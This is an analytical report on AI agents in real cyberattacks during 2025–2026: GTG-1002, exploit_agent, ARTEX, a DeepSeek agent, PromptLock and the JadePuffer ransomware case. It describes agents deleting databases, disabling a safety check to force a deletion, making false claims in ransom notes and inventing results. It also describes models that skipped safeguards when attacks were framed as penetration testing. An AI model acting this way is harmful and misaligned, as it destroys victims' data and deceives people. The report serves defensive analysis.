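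That conclusion applies to the models of September 2025. Even the later Claude Opus 4.6 got only halfway through The Last Ones on average, so the group plausibly needed people to keep its attacks on course. Newer models have finished that range unaided. It is also unclear how much Claude's mistakes held the group back. Most of the 30 or so targets apparently escaped a breach, but Anthropic does not say whether this was because of Claude's errors, the targets' defences or its banning of the accounts.

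### The grounds for naming China

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but did not explain why in either of its November publications. Klein gave some reasons in his interview with CyberScoop. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to be inactive on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

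The working hours are the weakest of these grounds. They are better evidence of salaried employees than of a particular country, and a careful group could fake them. Shared infrastructure is potentially much stronger evidence, but Klein did not say which servers or which earlier group he meant. Outsiders therefore cannot check it, and those who accept the attribution are mostly trusting Anthropic's judgement.

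Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that Chinese state hackers have access to private models, and questioned why they would use an American service whose owner was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the group may have thought Claude was the best tool available and worth the risk. Other spies seem to have made the same choice. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group that ran much of its work through Claude. Anthropic, which published the report, links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russian intelligence.

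China rejected the accusation. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcript *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics. He called such accusations groundless, said China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law, and objected to "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". He did not address any particular claim in Anthropic's report, which contained little evidence.

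### The dispute over Anthropic's evidence

Security researchers complained most about the lack of indicators of compromise in Anthropic's account. These are technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attacker's servers or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own records. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* lists them first among the details that good incident reports usually include but Anthropic's left out. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that Anthropic had shown off what its AI could do without giving defenders a single indicator.

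BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who dismissed Anthropic's report as "marketing guff". Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, argued that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing detection methods would probably catch them. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information about the attacks and received no answer.

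Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. The company did not want to release them publicly. This partly answers the complaint that defenders got nothing, although a firm like Fennick is unlikely to have such an agreement. It does not help the public judge whether Anthropic's account is true.

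Beaumont is right that the techniques were off-the-shelf, and Anthropic agrees. It reports that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and put its own development work into connecting them. Anthropic claims the campaign was new because an agent chose and combined familiar tools with little supervision. Existing defences might still detect each tool, as Beaumont says, but if Anthropic is right that some intrusions succeeded, those defences did not stop the group everywhere.

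A full list of indicators would have settled only part of the dispute. Investigators could use a server address in a victim's logs to confirm an intrusion, and it might help them link the attack to a known group, but they could not use it to check whether Claude did 80% of the work. For that, outsiders would need records of what the operators asked, what Claude did in response and how often somebody corrected it. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, came closest to asking for such records. She credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks, but pointed out that outsiders did not know how often people had intervened, how reliable Claude's output was, or which tasks ordinary tools could have done equally well.

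Anthropic had a commercial reason to publicise the case, since it argued in the same report that Claude's hacking abilities make it crucial for defence. But it also admitted that people had used Claude to break into government agencies, which would be embarrassing for a company to make up. The commercial motive is a better reason to doubt the report's emphasis, particularly on the 80 to 90% figure, than to doubt that the intrusions happened.

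### What has emerged since

The case soon received official recognition, but much of that recognition rests on Anthropic's own account. In a letter on 26 November 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic to testify and drew its description of the campaign from the company's report. The report was a main subject of the December hearing, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, and the witness who described the campaign was Logan Graham, an Anthropic employee. MITRE has added the case to its catalogue, but its entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, also cites Anthropic.

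Anthropic released more detail in June 2026, in a study by Guru and colleagues. They counted 30 techniques in the group's activity, spread over 13 of the 14 tactics that MITRE then used. Many medium-risk accounts in the study used at least as many techniques, but they gave the group the maximum risk score of 100 because of the way its framework chained the techniques together. They also wrote that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The November report had not mentioned critical infrastructure, though the term may cover some of the companies it did mention.

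In September 2026, Anthropic called the case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" and did not repeat its earlier "high confidence". The company may have become less certain or may only have used looser wording, and it did not comment on the change. It also said that criminals and lone individuals had since adopted the same approach.

Anthropic has answered its critics' main complaint in its newer cases. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the September report includes indicators of compromise that security teams can use. Two months before that report, Microsoft had published its own account of one of the Russia-linked group's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi. Comparable public confirmation of GTG-1002 from a victim, a government or another security company is hard to find.

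## Automated exploitation tools found in criminal use in 2026

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which the company's threat intelligence group published on 16 November, describes exploit_agent, a framework that looks for vulnerabilities, writes exploits for them and launches the attacks. The tool apparently needed nobody's approval, whereas the people behind GTG-1002 a year earlier had approved each break-in before Claude went ahead. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), exploit_agent was on an exposed staging server, a machine where an attacker had stored tools and stolen data and left them open to the internet.

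### How a patch becomes an attack

Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that attackers increasingly use language models to automate differential patch analysis, which means comparing the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch changed. Anyone who has both versions can do this, and the changes often point to the flaw. Suppose the March fix for Fennick's web shop made it check that a customer is logged in before displaying an order. An attacker who spots the new check can infer that the old version shows orders to anybody, and then look for shops that still run it.

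exploit_agent automates the whole sequence. It continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after patch announcements, searches the differences for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. It is connected to several language models, including leading commercial ones and others that run locally. If a commercial provider banned the operator's account, the tool could presumably carry on with the local models, though perhaps less well.

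The method produces attacks on n-days, because it has nothing to compare until a patch exists. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* therefore cautions that exploit_agent is not necessarily discovering unknown weaknesses. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, Google thinks language models are particularly effective against patched flaws because the search is narrower. The attacker can focus on a few sources, such as the two versions of the code, the release notes and published research, whereas finding a zero-day requires a much broader analysis. Fang and colleagues' results with GPT-4 fit this explanation.

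### What Google saw and what it did not establish

Google says this is the first time it has identified attackers who fully automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop". Besides the framework, the server held data stolen from victims and scripts for use after a break-in. The scripts could explore an internal network, guess passwords and install webshells, which are small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. They could also remove webshells left by other attackers. The operator evidently expected to find these, which makes sense for someone who breaks in through publicly known vulnerabilities.

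Google's data on victims suggest that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, but that is weak evidence of the operator's identity, since many people outside Russia write Russian and anyone can paste in a comment. One comment described the tool as a "pilot", so Google may have found it during an early trial. According to NTN24, another was an instruction to enter the access keys for the language models in the file and not in the chat. A chatbot helping to build the tool could have written that.

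According to NDTV, Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator attacked, who they were or who the operator was. Nor did it establish that an exploit written by exploit_agent was used to steal any of the data. The operator could have obtained the data by guessing passwords, or by breaking in manually before trying the new tool. A victim's logs could confirm that an exploit was used if they recorded one of the generated exploits working while the framework was running.

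The stolen data therefore show that the operator had real victims, and the code shows what the tool was built to do. Neither shows how well the tool worked. Some news coverage claimed more than this evidence supports, including TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*.

### What changed after September

Ten weeks earlier, Google had said it had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild". Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes that statement and describes a case that seems close to contradicting it. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated an attacker who had taken over an organisation's cloud systems and set up several AI agents there. The attacker used a coding chatbot to plan, build and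 run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials from third parties in under six hours. The agents managed the scanning and fixed problems without manual intervention.

Google evidently did not count this as a fully autonomous pipeline. The September report described partly automated sequences of scanning and exploitation, while exploit_agent also worked out the flaw from the patch and wrote the exploit. This is an advance, but exploit_agent covers only two stages of an attack, finding a weakness and getting in. Scripts for later stages were on the same server, but that does not mean an agent chose when to use them.

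Google's forecast also suggests that exploit_agent falls short of a complete autonomous attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that the company expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. This forecast is more careful than the title of a shorter Google post from the same day, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which implies that such attacks have already begun. The post also promotes a Google product for defending against them.

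### ARTEX and the FBI alert

exploit_agent seems to belong to one operator, but anyone can download ARTEX. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 as a tool for authorised penetration testing. An operator gives it an objective in plain language, and its agents turn the objective into actions. ARTEX contains no model of its own, so the operator connects it to one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek.

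The FBI said in an alert on 13 November that various malicious actors had used ARTEX since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* lists the targeted sectors as financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. According to the FBI, some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. ARTEX automates the slow work of listing a target's systems and trying to exploit them, so a small group can run several campaigns at once and people with little expertise can attempt complicated attacks. The FBI considers it especially good at finding systems, such as supplier portals and old services, that get less attention than a company's main applications.

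Claude had already worked at a similar speed for GTG-1002, but that group had to build its own framework first. Later attackers can use ARTEX instead.

Reports differ on how many victims it had in one case, which involved customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that backs up other companies' data. Infosecurity Magazine says the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customer environments, while NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* says only that they attempted to sign in to that many. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* supports the second version. It reports that Microsoft counted the attempts and attributed them to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, and that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, which would be about 7% of the total.

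Accounts of Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, differ even more. iAfrica reports that the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Both cite the security company CrowdStrike. The numbers might count different things, since one organisation can have many machines. Nine is the safer figure for organisations.

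People remained involved in the best documented thefts. An attacker who combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents obtained personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean banks. In another South Korean case, police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. The published accounts do not record how often these people corrected the agents or took over from them.

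Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, and denied involvement in the attacks. Copies and a commercial version are still circulating. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, some of which may belong to legitimate testers.

AI companies also have limited power to cut these attackers off. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most used on the attackers' systems because they were capable and cheap. It also found that the models showed no observable safeguards when the operator presented the work as penetration testing. Other attackers steal access to better models. Amazon's decoy servers recorded ARTEX agents searching for the keys that give access to AI services, then using the stolen keys to run more searches. Mandiant has investigated similar thefts in which the victim's bill exceeded $100,000 in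 a day.

### A DeepSeek agent that failed on its own

The most detailed record of such an agent at work comes from an operation whose automated attacks all failed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking operator who ran DeepSeek inside Hermes Agent, an open-source framework, and gave it orders through Telegram. In response to one order, the agent shared the operator's entire home directory on the internet, which let the researchers read the agent's logs, target lists and tool settings.

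In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent first tried a vulnerability in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It found 84 installations, one of them running a vulnerable version, but that installation lacked a setting the exploit required. The agent decided that Langflow was a poor target, compared ten product families and chose n8n, a much more popular program for automating office tasks. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 Chinese systems running n8n, checked roughly 40 of them and found three with vulnerable versions. The exploit needed an upload form that worked without a login, and none of the three had one. The record ends after a scan of more than 50 other systems, which also found no such form.

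Unit 42 counts more than 460 targets, including both the agent's attempts and the operator's manual ones. The confirmed successes came from the manual work. The operator stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages network access, and ran commands on 11 systems that used Marimo, a programming tool. Unit 42 also found signs that the operator had used OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, in the folders where the exploits were developed, but recovered no conversations with it. AI may have helped with the manual attacks too.

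Unit 42 concludes that the "margin of failure was narrow", because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* stresses the same point but acknowledges that the agent compromised nothing. This conclusion is too generous to the agent, which picked n8n because the program was widely used and the published exploit was popular, and only later noticed that the exploit needed an unprotected form. None of the systems it checked had one, so the condition may be rare. A better agent would have considered this before choosing its target.

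The company also claims that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. Much of the recorded work was counting installations with a search engine and checking version numbers, which a simple script can also do quickly. More distinctively, the agent abandoned a failed plan and formed another, apparently without help. However, Unit 42 recovered only the operator's first instruction and could not tell whether others followed.

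Symantec, another security company, captured an agent's instructions on a decoy server, but the agent's tools never ran there. The instructions can show what the attacker planned, but not whether the agent could have done it. The table compares this case with the others.

| Case | Attempts | Confirmed successes | Human steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| exploit_agent | Number not published | Stolen data on the server, with no established link to a generated exploit | Built and configured the tool; Google reports none during exploitation |
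| ARTEX, ConnectWise customers | Sign-ins to more than 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 | Set the objective; later involvement not published |
| ARTEX, Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations | At least nine, though another account says about 140 targets | Set the objective; later involvement not published |
| DeepSeek agent | Part of a total of more than 460 targets | None | One instruction recovered; others possible |
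| Same operator, working manually | The rest of that total | Data theft from three organisations and commands run on 11 systems | Chose the targets and ran the attacks |
| Symantec's captured agent | Tools never executed | None on the decoy | Not established |

Much of this evidence comes from careless operators. Both exploit_agent and the DeepSeek agent were discovered because servers were left open. Competent attackers are less likely to make that mistake, so the best of these tools may be more capable than the known cases suggest.

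### The shrinking time between patch and attack

In August 2026, TechRadar reports, attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing office printers, to run commands on servers without logging in. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attack traffic, dated the campaign to four days after the flaws became public. Defenders used to count on some delay between the release of a patch and the first attacks, while attackers worked out what the patch had fixed. Google's account of the campaign shows how short that delay can be. The campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and the attacker gained full control of a company's Windows accounts within minutes of getting in.

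The attacker probably used AI to build and test the exploits and to draw up the target list, but a skilled person can also write an exploit in four days. The speed with which one attacker prepared for so many targets is better evidence of AI use, although ordinary scanning programs can also compile long lists.

Google's wider figures are harder to interpret. Disclosed vulnerabilities and exploits for them both nearly doubled in number between January and August 2026. If they grew at about the same rate, the number of exploits per disclosed flaw barely changed, and attackers may just have had more flaws to exploit. AI could also be partly responsible for the rise in disclosed flaws, since defenders use it to find and report them.

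The average number of zero-days exploited each month rose from 8 in 2025 to 11 in 2026, with 22 in August. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, so August accounts for most of the increase. Ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the August figure if the cases were independent, but they may not have been, since one campaign can use several zero-days.

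The zero-day count also doesn't measure how quickly attackers respond to patches, because a zero-day attack happens before a patch exists. If exploit_agent worked only as Google described, it cannot explain the August figure. AI might have contributed in other ways. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced an earlier case in which an attacker had a zero-day exploit that the company believes was developed with AI, but one such case does not account for a monthly total of 22.

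The best supported conclusion is that AI speeds up attacks on known flaws. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly go after known, unfixed problems, "just with much greater speed and scale". Researchers can't measure AI's contribution from Google's monthly totals, which don't show how long attackers took to exploit each flaw after its patch or which attackers used AI.

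Counting published exploits would not help much, because many don't work. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online after the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October. Language models probably wrote them, and none of those Google described worked. Security teams still had to spend time checking them while looking for real attacks.

### Fast but easy to notice

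Google says current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". An agent that tries many weaknesses quickly produces bursts of traffic, and the tools leave recognisable traces in their requests and code. Google has written detection rules for ARTEX that flag unusual behaviour and volumes of activity. This kind of noise puts an attacker at a disadvantage against a company with a good security team, although it carried no penalty in AISI's early ranges.

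The noise an attack makes helps defenders only if someone responds in time. The FBI warns that ARTEX's speed leaves defenders little opportunity to coordinate before the attackers get what they want. If an intrusion at Fennick began at 2 a.m. and took three hours, even a clear alarm might go unread until the technician arrived at 9 a.m. Automatic blocking would help more, as would installing the March fix, which would remove the need to detect that particular attack.

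Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier as the models and tools improve. That is plausible, but stealth may improve more slowly than other skills, since GPT-6 Astra barely beat GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion in Irregular's tests. Attackers may also have little reason to slow down and hide while so many targets are unmonitored.

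## JadePuffer, a database extortion carried out by an AI agent

In late June 2026, according to the security company Sysdig, an AI agent tried to extort money from a company. It encrypted part of the company's data, deleted several databases and left a ransom note. Other tools that criminals used that year could find a weak server and get in within hours, but a person still had to turn the access into money.

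### How ransomware makes money

A gang that attacks Fennick with ransomware first needs access, perhaps through the unpatched shop. It encrypts the order database, and the backups too if it can reach them, then leaves a note with a price and a contact address. Fennick writes to the address, negotiates, pays in cryptocurrency and receives the key. Because the gang is selling the key, it must store it safely and keep it from Fennick until Fennick pays.

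*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) traces ransomware's encryption methods back to the AIDS Trojan of 1989, which used symmetric encryption, where one key both locks and unlocks the files. This is risky for the criminal because an expert may find the key in the program or on the victim's machine. Later strains such as CryptoLocker added asymmetric encryption, which uses a pair of keys. Typically, the program locks the victim's files with a new symmetric key, then locks that key with a public key it carries. Only the matching private key, which the gang keeps on its own machines, can unlock the symmetric key.

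Groups such as Maze and LockBit later also threatened to publish stolen data, a tactic known as double extortion, which gives even victims with good backups a reason to pay. Some developers rent their ransomware to other criminals for a subscription or a share of the profits. LockBit, which worked this way, accounted for 44% of ransomware incidents worldwide in 2022.

How much a victim will pay depends on how likely it thinks the key is to work. Suppose that rebuilding the order database would cost Fennick $200,000. Legal and moral objections aside, a key with a 90% chance of working is worth up to $180,000 to the company, and one with a 10% chance is worth only $20,000. A gang therefore profits from a reputation for returning data.

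### The 2025 extortion campaign that used Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a similar extortion scheme, in which a criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. He stole their data and threatened to publish it rather than encrypting it, so he had no encryption keys to manage.

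The operator gave Claude a file of standing instructions with his preferred methods and his priorities for choosing targets. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected credentials during the break-ins and sorted the stolen records. It studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. It wrote ransom notes with exact financial figures and employee numbers, threats based on the regulations of each victim's industry, and deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Claude also drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing the individuals named in the data.

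Anthropic puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but elsewhere in its report says some exceeded $500,000. It does not say whether anyone paid. The ransom notes and plans it published are simulations based on the originals, so outsiders cannot use them to judge the quality of Claude's actual work.

It is also unclear how closely the operator supervised the attacks. Anthropic says Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, but describes its role during the break-ins as real-time assistance and guidance, which suggests that a person was at the keyboard. Jacob Klein of Anthropic went further in an interview quoted by OODA Loop, saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

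### Ransomware 3.0 and PromptLock

At about the same time, Raz and his colleagues at New York University (NYU) built a prototype that needed no operator after it started. It carried plain-English instructions that a language model turned into malicious code on the victim's machine, whereas ordinary ransomware carries the code itself. The prototype's code therefore differed between runs, which makes it harder for antivirus software to recognise.

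The prototype works in four phases. It surveys the machine, picks out sensitive files, attacks them and writes a ransom note that refers to what it found. In each phase, the model writes a small program, the prototype runs it, and the model checks the result and corrects any errors. The model can write code to encrypt, steal or destroy files. The researchers matched encryption to a company server, theft to a personal computer and destruction to an industrial controller. They chose a simple cipher so that smaller models could write it correctly.

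Raz and colleagues used only open-weight models, partly because commercial providers would have blocked the requests, and the models still refused a few of the tasks. The researchers concluded that such models can write working ransomware components and carry an attack through all four phases. But the prototype automates only the middle of the business described above. It starts on a machine that is already infected, does not spread to other machines or evade security software, and does not handle negotiation or payment.

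Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NYU team uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, during testing. The security company ESET found a sample there in August 2025 and named it PromptLock. ESET presented it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, though it suspected a proof of concept. ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025) identifies the model it used as gpt-oss:20b, a small open-weight model. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, the mix-up was discovered two days after ESET's announcement. ESET (2025) then acknowledged that the prototype closely resembled its samples, but maintained that they were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

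### The attack stage by stage

Sysdig's case appears to have involved a real criminal. Michael Clark, the company's director of threat research, published the original account, *JADEPUFFER*, on 1 July 2026. Clark (2026) gave that name to the operator, but most people now use it for the attack.

The agent began with a server running Langflow, a program for building AI applications. A flaw in older versions lets anyone on the internet run code on the server without logging in. The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had listed it as actively exploited since 5 May 2025, so it was an n-day more than a year old.

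Once inside, the agent looked for database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, and keys to AI services and cloud accounts. It copied Langflow's database, read the contents and deleted its own working files. It also scanned the internal network and took a file of credentials from a storage system that still had its default password. To keep its access, it set the server to contact the attacker's machine every 30 minutes.

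The agent then used the Langflow server to attack a second server, which Clark believes was the target all along. This server was exposed to the internet and ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a system from Alibaba that stores settings for the small programs that make up a large application. The agent logged in to MySQL with the password for its most powerful account. It also attacked Nacos in several ways, including through a flaw known since 2021.

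At 19:34:24 the agent created an administrator account for itself on Nacos, and 12 seconds later it failed to log in. The tool it had used to prepare the password had probably returned nothing, which left the stored password blank. The agent tested two possible causes, then deleted the account and recreated it by another method. It sent this correction 31 seconds after the failed login and logged in 11 seconds later.

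The agent corrected other mistakes in the same way. It changed how it read the storage system's reply when the format was unexpected, and it gave up on forging login tokens when Nacos rejected one. Clark counts more than 600 distinct payloads, here meaning programs the agent wrote and sent during the attack. He says they came in a "compressed window" but doesn't give its length.

The agent spent about eight minutes checking whether it could break out of the database into the machine underneath, then moved on to extortion. It wrote a program to encrypt all 1,342 configuration records in Nacos, delete the originals and their history, and leave a ransom note in a new table. It then began deleting whole databases, starting with those it considered most valuable. One deletion failed because other data depended on the database, so the agent switched off the check that had blocked it and tried again.

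### Why payment could not restore the data

The encryption program created a random key and printed it once on the screen, but did not save it or send it to the operator. Well-designed ransomware would have encrypted this key with a public key and left the encrypted copy on the victim's machine. According to Clark, the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

Clark may be slightly too certain about this. The agent read the output of its earlier programs, which is how it learned that the login had failed. If it also received the output of the encryption program, a copy of the key might have survived in the operator's logs. Clark could not see the agent's configuration, so he cannot rule this out. To find the key, the operator would have had to keep the logs and know what to look for.

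Even if the encryption key had survived, it would not have restored the deleted databases. The agent claimed in its ransom note that it had encrypted customer data and personal information, but the encryption program that Sysdig published covers only the configuration records. The agent's later programs deleted customer databases outright. In a comment in one of these programs, the agent wrote that the data were already backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy there.

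The payment address was probably wrong too. It matches an example that appears throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation. But it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions. Somebody immediately moves each deposit elsewhere. Clark says the model may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case the wallet belongs to a stranger, or the operator may control it.

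The second explanation is very unlikely, because nobody can choose a Bitcoin address to match an existing one, and the operator would have to own the wallet that the documentation uses as its example. The operator, rather than the model, may have made the mistake by pasting the example into the instructions and forgetting to replace it. Whichever of them copied it, a victim who followed the note would probably have paid someone unconnected with the attack. A victim who first wrote to the email address in the note might have received the correct Bitcoin address, since the operator used the same email address again in July.

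A lost key leaves the victim worse off than ordinary ransomware does. If a gang demands $50,000 from Fennick and returns a working key, Fennick loses the $50,000 and some trade. If the key no longer exists, Fennick wastes days on negotiation, pays the $50,000 and still has to spend $200,000 on rebuilding. Fennick couldn't tell from the ransom note that the key was gone, but it could ask the gang to decrypt a few records before it pays, which an operator without the key couldn't do.

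WatchGuard's *Ransomware*, a tracker of known strains, therefore describes the attack as effectively a wiper, which is malware that destroys data. The operator apparently intended extortion, since someone who wanted only to destroy data would not have needed a ransom note. But criminals have less reason to prevent such mistakes when an attack costs them little. An operator who spends a few dollars on an agent can lose most of his keys and still collect from victims who do not know their data are gone.

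### What Sysdig observed and what it inferred

Sysdig's reports contain several signs that the Langflow server was a decoy, though Sysdig never calls it one. Clark writes that the agent saved the stolen credentials "inside the jail", a term for a closed environment in which a program can do no harm. He also mentions "planted" text on the target that the agent read and acted on. In July, after Sysdig had published its report, the operator got into the same server again through the same flaw, although an ordinary owner would surely have installed the update by then.

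Researchers often use decoys to study such attacks. In *Decoy Databases*, Song, Smaragdakis and Griffioen set up 278 exposed decoy databases for 20 days. A decoy gives an excellent record of what an attacker does to it. But for the second server, which Sysdig describes as a real company's production system, the evidence is mainly the programs that the agent sent from the first one.

| Event | Sysdig's evidence | How well established |
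|---|---|---|
| Break-in at the Langflow server | Its record of activity on the server | Observed |
| Theft of credentials there | A captured copy of the stolen file | Observed, though the file may have been bait |
| Administrator account on the second server | Captured programs and a timed sequence of failed and successful logins | Reported with results, but seen only from the first server |
| Encryption of 1,342 records | A captured program and the agent's ransom note | Inferred |
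| Deletion of databases | Captured programs, including a second attempt after a failure | Inferred |
| Copying of data to another server | A comment in the agent's code | Claimed only by the agent |
| Payment of a ransom | None | Not reported |

The figure of 1,342 seems to come from the agent. Its first note gave no number, and two minutes later it replaced the note with one that did. The count may well be correct, but an agent's report of its own success needs checking, because Claude invented results during the GTG-1002 campaign. Clark also treats the key as unrecoverable, which suggests that Sysdig had the instructions for the encryption but did not capture the output of the program that printed the key.

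The encryption and deletions probably still happened. The agent had full control of the database, the programs look workable, and the agent's corrections respond to specific errors that a real system would produce. The victim could confirm the loss, but Sysdig has not named the victim. No other company has published independent evidence of the attack, and the news coverage relies on Sysdig's report and on interviews with Clark. Sysdig also sells software for detecting intrusions of this kind, which gives it a reason to stress how new the attack was.

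### Whether it was the first fully agentic ransomware attack

Sysdig called the attack the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", an extortion operation that a language model drove from end to end. Clark qualified this within a week in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, saying that a person had set up the operation, supplied its servers and chosen the victim. The commented code and the speed of the corrections are good evidence that an AI carried out the technical steps, but they give little indication of what the operator had told it to do.

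Juraj Janosik of ESET told Hindustan Times that there was no evidence that the agent had chosen the target, set the scope or started the operation. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, complained that people had begun using the name JadePuffer for the agent instead of the operator, and so overlooked the person responsible. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Walton's view that the operator looked like an amateur who had let an agent encrypt a system without making sure it kept the key.

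The origin of the database password matters most for the claim of autonomy. With that password, an attacker could encrypt or delete everything in the database without breaking into anything else. Sysdig did not see the agent find it on the victim's systems, and Clark's report gives its origin as unknown. The story became more definite as others retold it:

- CyberScoop took the missing evidence to indicate that a person had obtained the password in an earlier break-in.
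- HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, which reprints part of a TechCrunch article, states that someone obtained it separately and handed it to the operation.
- Financial Express adds that the earlier break-in was unrelated and that a person fed the password directly to the agent.
- ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* has the operator finding "the initial credentials to break in", although the agent entered the first server through a flaw that required none.

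The operator could plausibly have stolen the password earlier, and Clark may have told reporters more than he wrote. But the operator could also have bought it, or the agent could have found or guessed it in a session that Sysdig did not record. If the operator supplied the password, the agent did less on its own than the headlines suggested, because a person gave it the most important means of access.

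It is also unclear which model the agent used. CyberScoop reports that Sysdig found evidence of several models, but the evidence it mentions is that the agent accessed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini services, which an attacker would want whatever model the agent used. According to Financial Express, researchers at Microsoft suspect an open-weight model.

Whether JadePuffer was the first attack of its kind depends on the definition. Klein had already described Claude as running an extortion campaign from end to end in 2025. That campaign had far more known victims, but it involved no encryption, and the operator seems to have worked alongside Claude. The NYU prototype encrypted files without supervision, but only in tests. JadePuffer may therefore be the first publicly documented case in which an agent went from break-in to ransom note against what seems to have been a real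 company. It was not a complete extortion operation in the commercial sense, since nobody is known to have negotiated or paid.

### ENCFORGE, the operator's second attempt

The operator soon returned with better software. On 20 July, Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the agent had gone back to the same Langflow server and tried to install a ransomware program called ENCFORGE. The attack came from the same internet address as before, and the new ransom note contained the same email address. Sysdig had published both addresses, so an imitator could have copied the email address, but would have had little reason to direct victims to someone else.

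ENCFORGE corrects the main mistake of the first attack by encrypting files with a symmetric key and locking that key with the operator's public key, so the operator can recover the symmetric key after payment. It targets about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, their training datasets and the indexes that AI applications search. Like the first attack, it relies on encryption alone, since the program cannot send data out.

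Clark estimates that rebuilding a company's customised AI model would cost $75,000 to $500,000 in computing and labour, and more if the attacker also encrypted the training data. ENCFORGE's design keeps the data recoverable for a victim who pays, so it does not seem built to "destroy" AI models, though Clark describes it that way. It is unknown whether the operator would restore the data after payment.

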